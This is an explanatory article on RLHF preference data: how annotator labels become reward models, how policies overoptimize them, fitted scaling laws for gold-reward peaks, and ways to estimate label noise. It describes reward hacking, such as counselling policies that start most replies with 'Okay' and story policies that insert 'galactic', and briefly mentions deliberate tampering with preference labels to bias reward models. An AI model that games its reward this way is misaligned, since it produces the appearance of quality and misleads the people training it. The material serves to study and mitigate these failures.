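# Preference data quality, reward model exploitation, and the auditing of preference datasets

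## How human comparisons become a reward that a policy can exploit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The prompt, the two responses and the label together form a preference pair. Developers fit a reward model to many such pairs so that it can score any response, then adjust the language model, which at this stage is called the policy, until its responses score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) presents these steps as the standard recipe and describes the reward model as at best a proxy for what people want. The quality of preference data matters so much because the reward model is an imperfect proxy.

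For mathematics and programming, developers have largely moved to verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer matches or the tests pass. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) treats such checks as today's standard but defends preference reward models for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where no program can judge quality. New research still builds on preference reward models. *RRC* (2026), for example, trains reward models for open-ended chat on 40,500 labelled examples from the public dataset HelpSteer3. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also counts safety training among the uses in which human comparisons remain central.

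### From annotator to label

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 70 annotators labelled a safety dataset. The dataset uses prompts that testers had written to provoke harmful answers, with several responses to each from a small open model. An annotator first reads each response with its prompt and checks the response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and drug abuse. The response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The annotator then ranks the responses to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one.

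Ji and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks how to make methamphetamine. If response A declines and offers help with addiction, while response B sets out a procedure, annotators will label A as more harmless. They may well label B as more helpful, because the instructions define helpfulness by quality, clarity and relevance alone. The same two responses can thus carry opposite labels, so a dataset that omits the instructions leaves out part of what its labels mean.

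The AI company Anthropic used looser instructions for its Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH). For the harmless part, annotators tried to provoke the model without being given a definition of harm, then marked only which of two responses was more harmful. The other became the "chosen" response. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of these chosen responses, a tenth of the total. They judged 43.7 percent to be harmful, chosen only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or printing meaningless symbols. Only the remaining 11.8 percent served the dataset's purpose by refusing or explaining the harm.

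A chosen response is better than one particular alternative but may still be bad. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that a model can still learn from two wrong answers if the comparison between them is right. The label also omits how strong the preference was. Anthropic's annotators marked their choice on an eight-point scale, but training reduced it to a binary signal, so clear preferences and near ties count the same.

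### From labels to a score

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

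If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 percent. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores from two separately trained reward models are not on a common scale.

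Training uses the logistic loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's label. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 if it favors the response the annotator chose and 1.31 if it favors the other. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the pair's label, so pairs that the model already predicts well have little influence on the update.

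Mislabelled pairs can have a large effect on the reward model's training. Suppose the model already favours the refusal in the methamphetamine pair by 3 points, but the annotator clicked on the wrong response. The model then gives the recorded label a probability of 5 percent, and the pair's gradient is about twenty times as large as it would be with the correct label. A large network can lower the loss by memorizing such a pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this memorization of errors and warns that policy training then amplifies them. Lambert notes that developers commonly train on the pairs only once to keep the reward model from overfitting.

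### From score to policy

Several algorithms can update the policy. Baldo and colleagues use a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. The update makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

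Suppose a reward model scores four responses to the methamphetamine prompt: 2.5 for a refusal that offers help, 1.5 for a bare refusal, 1.0 for a string of meaningless symbols and −3.0 for a procedure. The average is 0.5. The procedure is 3.5 points below the average, so the update makes it much less likely, as the developer intended. But the symbols are half a point above the average, so the update makes them more likely. Chehbouni and colleagues raise this concern about HH, where many of the chosen responses were failures of this sort.

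Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, so the objective becomes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's responses and expressed in nats. At 0 nats the two models behave identically. At 1 nat the policy gives its own responses about 2.7 times their original probability, on a geometric average, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to increase its reward.

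Best-of-n is a simpler form of optimization that does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest score is kept. When no two scores tie, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Experimenters can therefore set the amount of optimization exactly, although reaching large divergences requires an enormous number of samples. Other methods do not use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so faulty labels still affect it.

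### Why optimization finds the errors

A policy can write far more kinds of response than any set of preference pairs covers. The reward model's scores are based on human judgement where the pairs are dense, but elsewhere the model extrapolates, and some of its scores are too high. A kind of response that it scores well above its true quality is a blind spot. Ordinary sampling might rarely produce such responses, but optimization tends to find them because it searches for high scores.

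Researchers distinguish the proxy reward from the gold reward. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that the policy is trained against, and the gold reward is the score from the standard that the experiment treats as the truth. Exploitation, or overoptimization, is the stage of training in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls. The peak KL is the KL divergence at which gold reward is highest.

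The general pattern, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a mild form of it, the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the proxy reward gained through best-of-n is then error, but gold reward still rises. For gold reward to fall, errors must grow faster than quality as the search moves away from the starting model. There is good reason to expect this with a reward model, because moving in that direction usually also leads away from the responses that annotators compared.

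Baldo and colleagues observed this exploitation when they trained a policy to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model they had fitted to psychologists' preferences. In place of a gold reward, they used an outside benchmark graded by language models. The benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the proxy reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. In a parallel run on short stories, nearly every story at the end contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does a patient no harm, but a small preference in the reward model becomes a problem when it takes over most of the output.

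They then tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to its roughly 30,000 training pairs. Each new pair set a clean response against one with a known exploit. The policy exploited the new model as well, mostly through different behaviours. Accuracy on held-out pairs had hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, so it could not be used to predict what would happen under optimization. The experiment is not a fair test of better human data, though, because they built the new pairs from the policy's own output and took as preferred only responses that the old reward model already scored highly. This could carry that model's other errors into the new one.

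### Four defects in the labels

Blind spots would exist even if every label were correct. Defective labels add new ones or enlarge existing ones, and the right remedy depends on the defect.

Random errors come from fatigue, haste or a slip of the mouse. They weaken the preference signal without reversing it. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, a pair of responses that people would decide 90 to 10 appears as 74 to 26, and the fitted gap between their reward scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. Collecting more pairs, adding a second annotator and taking a majority vote all help.

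Other pairs are ambiguous, and people differ on them without anyone making a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples: one user wants a detailed answer that another finds wordy, and caution is welcome in a safety-critical setting but irritating in a chat. Ji and colleagues found that their annotators agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 61 percent of the time on which of two responses was less harmful, where chance agreement would be 50 percent. A majority vote hides this disagreement, so it makes more sense to keep the split of the votes or to state whose preference the dataset is meant to record. Deleting the disputed pairs would remove complex and ambiguous prompts first, because they draw the most disagreement. Estimates of label noise can also count these pairs as errors, which is one reason to be careful with figures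 such as the 39 percent that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives for HH.

Systematic bias is harder to notice because annotators who share a bias agree with one another. Lambert lists biases toward long answers, certain formatting and flattery, as well as undue weight on a response's opening words. Collecting more labels with the same bias only reinforces it in the reward model. Remedies have to target the specific bias, for example by controlling for length in comparisons, or by using fact-checking and expert labels where annotators prefer fluent but false answers.

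Deliberate tampering can also bias a reward model. *SAFER* (2025) reviews studies in which very small changes to the labels were enough to do this. An attacker can choose pairs that look ordinary, so a filter that searches for odd labels may miss them. Protection depends more on controlling who can edit the data and recording every change than on filtering.

A single label per pair is not enough to tell which of these defects produced it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues against relying on a richer noise model, with extra parameters for each annotator and item, to account for the irregularities. It sorts annotators' answers into its own four types and holds that they need different treatment, which extra parameters cannot provide. The argument is convincing for bias and ambiguity, where the developer first has to decide what the labels should record. But diagnosis requires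 repeated or reworded questions, which are expensive, and how much of it a developer must pay for before the data noticeably improve is an open question.

### Improving the data and checking the claims

Two kinds of work follow from this. The first improves the pairs so that exploitation comes later, at a higher peak KL, or does less damage. A developer can remove low-quality pairs (filtering), correct their labels (relabelling) or give them less influence (reweighting). Curation covers every choice that turns raw annotations into the training set. Two sorts of study test whether these measures work. Some researchers flip labels artificially, so they know exactly which ones are wrong, but these errors are usually far tidier than real ones. Others clean real human data, for which nobody has a complete list of the errors. A method that works on artificial errors may not work on real ones.

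The second kind of work is the dataset audit, in which someone outside the developer's data team checks the developer's claim to have done the first. Auditors use provenance, the record of who or what produced each prompt, response and label, when, and under which instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues believed their 2024 study of HH was the first external audit of a preference dataset. Developers had already trained more than 200 models on HH by then. The team could read the pairs because Anthropic had published them, but most auditors cannot count on such access. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

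## Measuring how quickly a policy exploits a reward model

A test of whether better preference pairs delay exploitation calls for a great many judgements of quality. Each version of the dataset needs its own reward model, and for every one of those models someone has to judge the policy's responses at each stage of optimization. Human annotators are too slow and too expensive for this, so most researchers appoint a large reward model as the judge and treat its scores as the truth. The measurement then runs as follows:

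1. Choose the gold standard and use it to label pairs of responses.
2. Prepare the versions of the dataset under comparison and train one proxy on each. Keep the prompts, responses, number of pairs and training settings the same, except for whatever the test is about.
3. Optimize against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and save responses at regular intervals.
4. Score the saved responses with both the proxy and the gold standard, average over many prompts, and plot the two curves against the KL divergence.
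5. Read off the peak KL, the gold reward at that point, and the gap between proxy and gold reward at a KL divergence chosen in advance.

Peak KL shows how far the policy can move before further optimization lowers gold reward. Peak gold reward shows how much real improvement optimizing the proxy can produce, and the gap between proxy and gold reward shows how much the proxy overstates that improvement.

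### The 2022 experiment

The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The gold standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers always labelled the response with the higher gold score "preferred". They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

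The proxies were deliberately smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reuse this design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and explain that the size difference imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture in full. Every label agreed with the gold reward, so any exploitation came from limited data and limited models. The experiment is therefore a baseline for studies that add label noise.

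To put the proxy and gold curves on a common scale, Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They then rescaled each proxy so that its score gaps matched the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. Without these adjustments, a proxy can appear to overstate quality only because its scores are larger.

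"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports experiments that optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. With both methods, gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

This curve is clear only in the average over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top response of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top response of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes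 too, but the experiment can't detect them because it treats gold scores as the truth.

### Where gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold curve when it is expressed in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Anthropic's HH dataset, gives an argument for using d. Doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles its effect on reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so reward should at first grow in proportion to d. In the paper's training runs, it approximately did.

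With R as the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the formulas are:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to the measured gold rewards. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise in the proxy shows up as a low α, while β mostly reflects failures on responses unlike those in the training pairs. This is an interpretation rather than a result, but it is useful for work on data quality because defects in the labels could affect either coefficient.

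Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n:

R′(d) = α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/2β

The peak KL is the square of this, α²/4β², and substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gold reward of α²/4β. A figure caption in the 2022 paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that expression gives the position of the peak, not its height. For reinforcement learning:

R′(d) = α − β ln d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

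Here the peak KL is exp(2α/β − 2) and the peak gold reward is βd*.

Suppose a team fits the best-of-n formula to two reward models, one trained on clean pairs and one on defective pairs. The coefficients below are invented for illustration.

| | Clean pairs | Defective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| β | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| d* | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Peak KL (nats) | 6.25 | 2.56 |
| n at the peak | about 1,400 | about 34 |
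| Peak gold reward | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| Gold reward at n = 34 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Gold reward at n = 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.44 |

The defects lower α by a fifth and raise β by a quarter. This halves the peak gold reward, cuts the KL at the peak by a factor of 2.4, and cuts the number of samples at the peak by a factor of about 40. All three figures describe the same pair of curves, so a report that gives only the ratio of sample counts makes the damage look far worse than one that gives gold reward.

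Peak KL alone can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how much the policy improves before gold reward starts to fall. With a reward model that has α = 0.4 and β = 0.08, gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, as it does with the clean one, but the peak is only 0.5, less than half as high.

The fitted peak is more sensitive to small fitting errors in reinforcement learning, because α/β sits inside an exponential. With α = 1, raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak KL from 20 nats to 7.4. Careful researchers will therefore repeat the training with different random seeds and report the observed peak beside the fitted one. The range of the experiment also matters, because a team that stopped at n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, would not see gold reward fall in the clean column of the table.

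The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold curve up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because several alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, and they note that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy curve.

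### Choosing the unit of speed

"Quickly" can refer to training steps, data, KL divergence or proxy reward, and the ranking of two runs can change with the choice.

The simplest way to measure how quickly a policy exploits a reward model is to count training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical model whose gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72 percent. The reward came from written grading criteria instead of a model of human preferences, but the curves have the same shape. A developer can use the step where the gold score peaks to decide when to stop that run, but it is of little use for predicting the peak in another run, because the learning rate, the batch size and the KL penalty all affect how much the policy changes in each step.

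In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the initial policy, so a plot against training steps would show exploitation coming later. Plotted against KL divergence, gold reward followed the same curve with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping and did not make the reward model harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

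For methods that train directly on preference pairs, such as DPO, a natural measure of training progress is the share of the dataset the policy has seen. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. When they allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, performance peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined, so a developer who evaluated only at the end of the pass would miss the peak.

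KL divergence removes some of these accidents and works well when the optimization method is the same. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. But KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, so without a penalty its KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the number of steps. Bai and colleagues mention values of up to about 100 nats as typical of their training. Reaching 100 nats with best-of-n would take more than 10⁴³ responses per prompt.

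KL divergence counts every change to the policy, whether or not it affects reward. Adopting a different but equally good phrasing increases KL divergence without increasing reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. A peak at 20 nats under PPO therefore does not show that PPO is safer than best-of-n with a peak at 6. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO started with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak gold reward.

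Proxy reward is a better horizontal axis than KL divergence for comparing optimization methods against one reward model. It is awkward for comparing datasets, because each dataset yields a different proxy with its own scale. A study of data quality does better to fix the optimization method and starting policy, plot results against KL divergence, and report the peak gold reward and the KL divergence at which it occurs.

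*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the starting model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true KL divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its n samples. This is usually true for long answers, but not when a safety-trained model often gives the same one-line refusal. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for repeats by using the starting model's probability of the selected response.

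There is no formula for the KL divergence of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so researchers estimate it from sampled responses. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the standard estimator is correct on average but can be negative on a small sample, even though the true value is never negative. A peak KL estimated from few responses therefore needs an error bar.

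Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, condense the two curves into one number by dividing the area between the fitted proxy and gold curves by the area under the gold curve. A value of 0 means the proxy tracks the gold standard perfectly. Across 14 reward models for mathematics, this number was closely related to the performance of the resulting policies. But it depends on how far the experimenter extends the curves, and it doesn't show whether a gap opened early or late. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, instead tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training. The correlation stays near 1 while the two agree and falls towards 0 as exploitation sets in, so it could serve as a warning during a run.

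Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that mean rewards miss disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most, and compares whole distributions of scores instead. In simulated robot tasks, *CriticHack* (2026) found that overall success could rise while one kind of failure became more common. Similarly, a policy in safety training could become more helpful on average while giving dangerous instructions slightly more often. A gold reward that combines helpfulness and safety could still rise, so it makes sense to plot known failures separately.

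### Working without a gold model

A developer with a dataset of human labels has no gold model that generated them. Bai and colleagues describe the most direct solution, which is to save snapshots of the policy during training and have annotators compare the snapshots' responses. This measures what people prefer, but each additional snapshot requires new labels.

Their cheaper alternative is to split the preference pairs in half and train a separate reward model on each half. The policy trains against the first model, and the second scores the results. In their experiments, the two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) applies the same idea to best-of-n, with two models trained on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) ran this test on two public datasets of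 human preferences. The two models' scores diverged only at high values of n on HH, but began to diverge at around n = 4 on SHP, which comes from Reddit.

This does not show that HH has better labels, because the two reward models may share the same failures, as Bai and colleagues warn. If annotators in both halves favour long answers, both models will reward length and continue to agree while the policy exploits that preference. The split test is sensitive to errors that differ between the halves, such as those from random labels or too few pairs, but it can easily miss a systematic bias.

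Some tasks have an independent standard for judging responses. Kim and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, so correctness could serve as the gold reward, but they still needed over 500,000 model runs to evaluate one reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their models' summaries with human-written ones and used the win rate as the gold reward. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error, so we cannot tell from these data which formula is better. Baldo and colleagues used an external benchmark in much the same role for their counselling model. A language model used as a judge may share biases with the annotators or the proxy, so it helps to check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

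Accuracy on held-out pairs appears to be a poor substitute for optimizing against a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and models of similar accuracy produced different policies. The failed repair of the counselling reward model is consistent with this, although Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are about equally robust. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call full training runs the gold-standard test but prohibitively expensive, and try to predict their outcome from human-preference and correctness tasks. Such predictions can help a developer choose which reward models to test. The next step can be best-of-n on a few hundred prompts, which takes little compute because it requires no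 policy training.

### How much the number of pairs matters

Judging a filter requires knowing what the pairs it removes would have contributed. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that threshold, more data improved reward models of every size.

Making four passes over the same 2,000 pairs instead of one lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different pairs lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. Larger reward models did not cross the threshold much earlier, but Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicts some of their other internal findings. They also found no clear rule for how α and β change with the amount of data.

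In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias argued in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. A small K keeps the policy from moving far enough to use everything in the data, but once K is large, the data limit the gain and more optimization adds nothing.

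The proof treats the gold reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so at most about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. The dataset holds no information about responses outside the comparisons, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Even a perfect method can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM relevant responses in the dataset. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The gain grows slowly with data because the best of 2,000 draws is only a little better than the best of 1,000.

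K also limits the gain. The starting policy chooses responses without regard to their gold reward, and raising the average of a normally distributed reward by Δ requires a KL divergence from it of at least Δ²/2σ². A policy limited to K nats can therefore gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. This uses at most M comparisons and produces a complete ranking, from which the policy picks the best relevant response. For large M and K, the result is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. If the labels are noisy, the researchers rank each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and the errors average out as the number of opponents grows.

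By this reasoning, K should increase by the same amount as log(pM), so halving the dataset lowers the useful KL divergence by log 2, or about 0.7 nats. This is a guide to how much optimization the data can support, but it doesn't predict the KL at which gold reward peaks for an actual reward model. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, so optimizing it more strongly never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models are less accurate, which is why gold reward can fall after the peak.

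Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

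For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M and 57.1 percent for M. Log M explained 99.0 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the proposed law. For the two larger proxies, the tests favoured the square root of log M over log M. The results firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but the evidence for the exact form of the logarithmic law is weaker. The smooth fit also shows no sign of the 2,000-comparison threshold, though only a few of the ten datasets were that small.

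They then repeated the experiment for the two smaller proxies with noisy labels. They drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, instead of always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless ones. The law still explained between 94.7 and 96.3 percent of the variation, compared with 97 to 99 percent in the noiseless runs. For the smallest proxy, plain log M now fitted slightly better.

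A good fit means only that gold reward still rises with data along the same kind of curve, and the whole curve can be lower. The noise was also of a benign kind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, most of the altered labels fall on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm, and the reward model's training loss assumes exactly this pattern. Flipping labels regardless of how clear the choice was is a harder test, and a consistent human bias is harder still.

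The law also allows a rough estimate of how much gain is lost by discarding data. The square root of the natural logarithm of M is 3.551 at 300,000 comparisons and 3.452 at 150,000, so halving the dataset lowers this term by about 2.8 percent. The fitted curves have the form a + b√log M, however, so the loss in total gain also depends on the constant a. If, for illustration, the gain were zero at 600 comparisons, the same halving would reduce it by almost 10 percent. This is still a modest loss for a large dataset, and a filter that removes many good pairs along with the bad ones could still have a net benefit. Halving a dataset of 1,200 pairs has a larger effect, lowering the term itself by 5 percent.

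This estimate applies most directly to a developer who removes whole prompts at random, because Aouad and colleagues changed M by adding prompts while keeping 300 pairs per prompt. A filter that deletes disputed pairs could remove most of the pairs on a subject such as self-harm, and the developer could not detect this loss from the total number of remaining pairs.

The experiments also differ from real training in two ways. A reward model produced all the labels, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences as a next step. They also did not train a policy, but tested best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring responses from a fixed sample. A policy in real training can move towards responses that the starting model would almost never write, and a sample of 8,192 responses per prompt is unlikely to contain them.

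## Estimating how noisy a preference dataset is

Before filtering, a data team needs to estimate roughly what share of its preference pairs are wrong. Some filters take this figure as a setting. The one in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, for example, discards a share of the data equal to that estimate. Overestimating the noise therefore removes good pairs, and underestimating it leaves errors in the training set.

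Counting labeling errors directly requires an independent standard. Robot simulations have one because the simulator computes the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences on two simulated manipulation tasks with that reward and found that 60 percent of the labels on one task and 55 percent on the other contradicted it. The paper calls this noise, but random errors alone would not push the figure much above 50 percent, so the annotators were probably judging by something other than the simulator's reward. Open-ended text has no true reward to compare with, so a team has to infer the noise from how well the labels agree with each other or with a model.

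### Agreement between annotators

The simplest method is to have two people label the same random sample of pairs independently and count how often they agree. Turning agreement into an error rate takes two assumptions: each pair has one correct label, and the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose each annotator is right 85 percent of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

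0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

Agreement of 74.5 percent therefore corresponds to an error rate of 15 percent, although the annotators disagree on 25.5 percent of the pairs. For two equally accurate annotators who agree on a share a of the pairs, the accuracy of each is:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Published agreement rates are mostly between 60 and 75 percent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6 percent among the people who labelled OpenAI's InstructGPT data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76 percent for a summarization dataset. By the formula, 60 percent agreement means 28 percent of labels are wrong, and 75 percent agreement means 15 percent are wrong.

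The crowd workers' error rate implied by the Anthropic figure depends on how accurate the researchers were. If the two groups were equally accurate, each would be wrong on 24.5 percent of pairs, but if the researchers were always right, the crowd workers would be wrong on 37 percent.

This method needs only a second label on 1,000 random pairs to measure agreement to within about 3 percentage points. However, its noise estimate is unreliable when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose a confident tone misleads both annotators on the same 10 percent of pairs, and on the rest each is right 83 percent of the time. They still agree on about 74.5 percent of pairs, but a quarter of each annotator's labels are now wrong. This example is realistic, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that the assertiveness of a text skews how many factual errors annotators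 perceive in it.

The estimate can also be too high. If people are unanimous on 49 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the other 51 percent, two annotators will again agree on 74.5 percent of the pairs, even though neither has made a mistake.

### Why disagreement is not the same as error

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the causes of disagreement in HH. Three lab members relabelled 160 pairs, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part, and could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The majority preferred the response that HH marks as rejected in 25 percent of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25 percent. Agreement among the three was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

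The researchers then sorted the pairs with low agreement by cause. Only 2 percent were mislabelled. In 37 percent, the annotators applied the same criterion but set different thresholds. In 29 percent they used different criteria, with some preferring a quick answer and others a clarifying question, for example. In 28 percent the best answer depended on taste, as with a prompt about what to visit in San Diego. The remaining 4 percent had misinformation or irrelevant content in both responses.

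When a label is plainly mistaken, a fresh panel will tend to agree that it is wrong. In one such pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked what else the assistant would recommend. The chosen response kept talking about board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together. A team that treats disputed pairs as its errors will therefore miss many of the real mistakes and count differences of taste as errors.

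Forced choices produce another kind of noise. When both responses are harmful or false, an annotator who has to pick one may choose almost at random. A "both are bad" option would help, but more careful annotators would not, because the annotator did nothing wrong. With 160 pairs, each of the 25 percent figures has a margin of error of about 7 points, and people outside the lab might have judged the pairs differently.

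How a team asks for a judgement also affects the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that 60 percent of the feedback it studied could yield contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators rated or ranked responses. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that preferences also drift over time, so a different label a year later may record a change of mind. A team measuring agreement should keep the original instructions and question format and collect the second labels soon after the first.

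### Repeated labels

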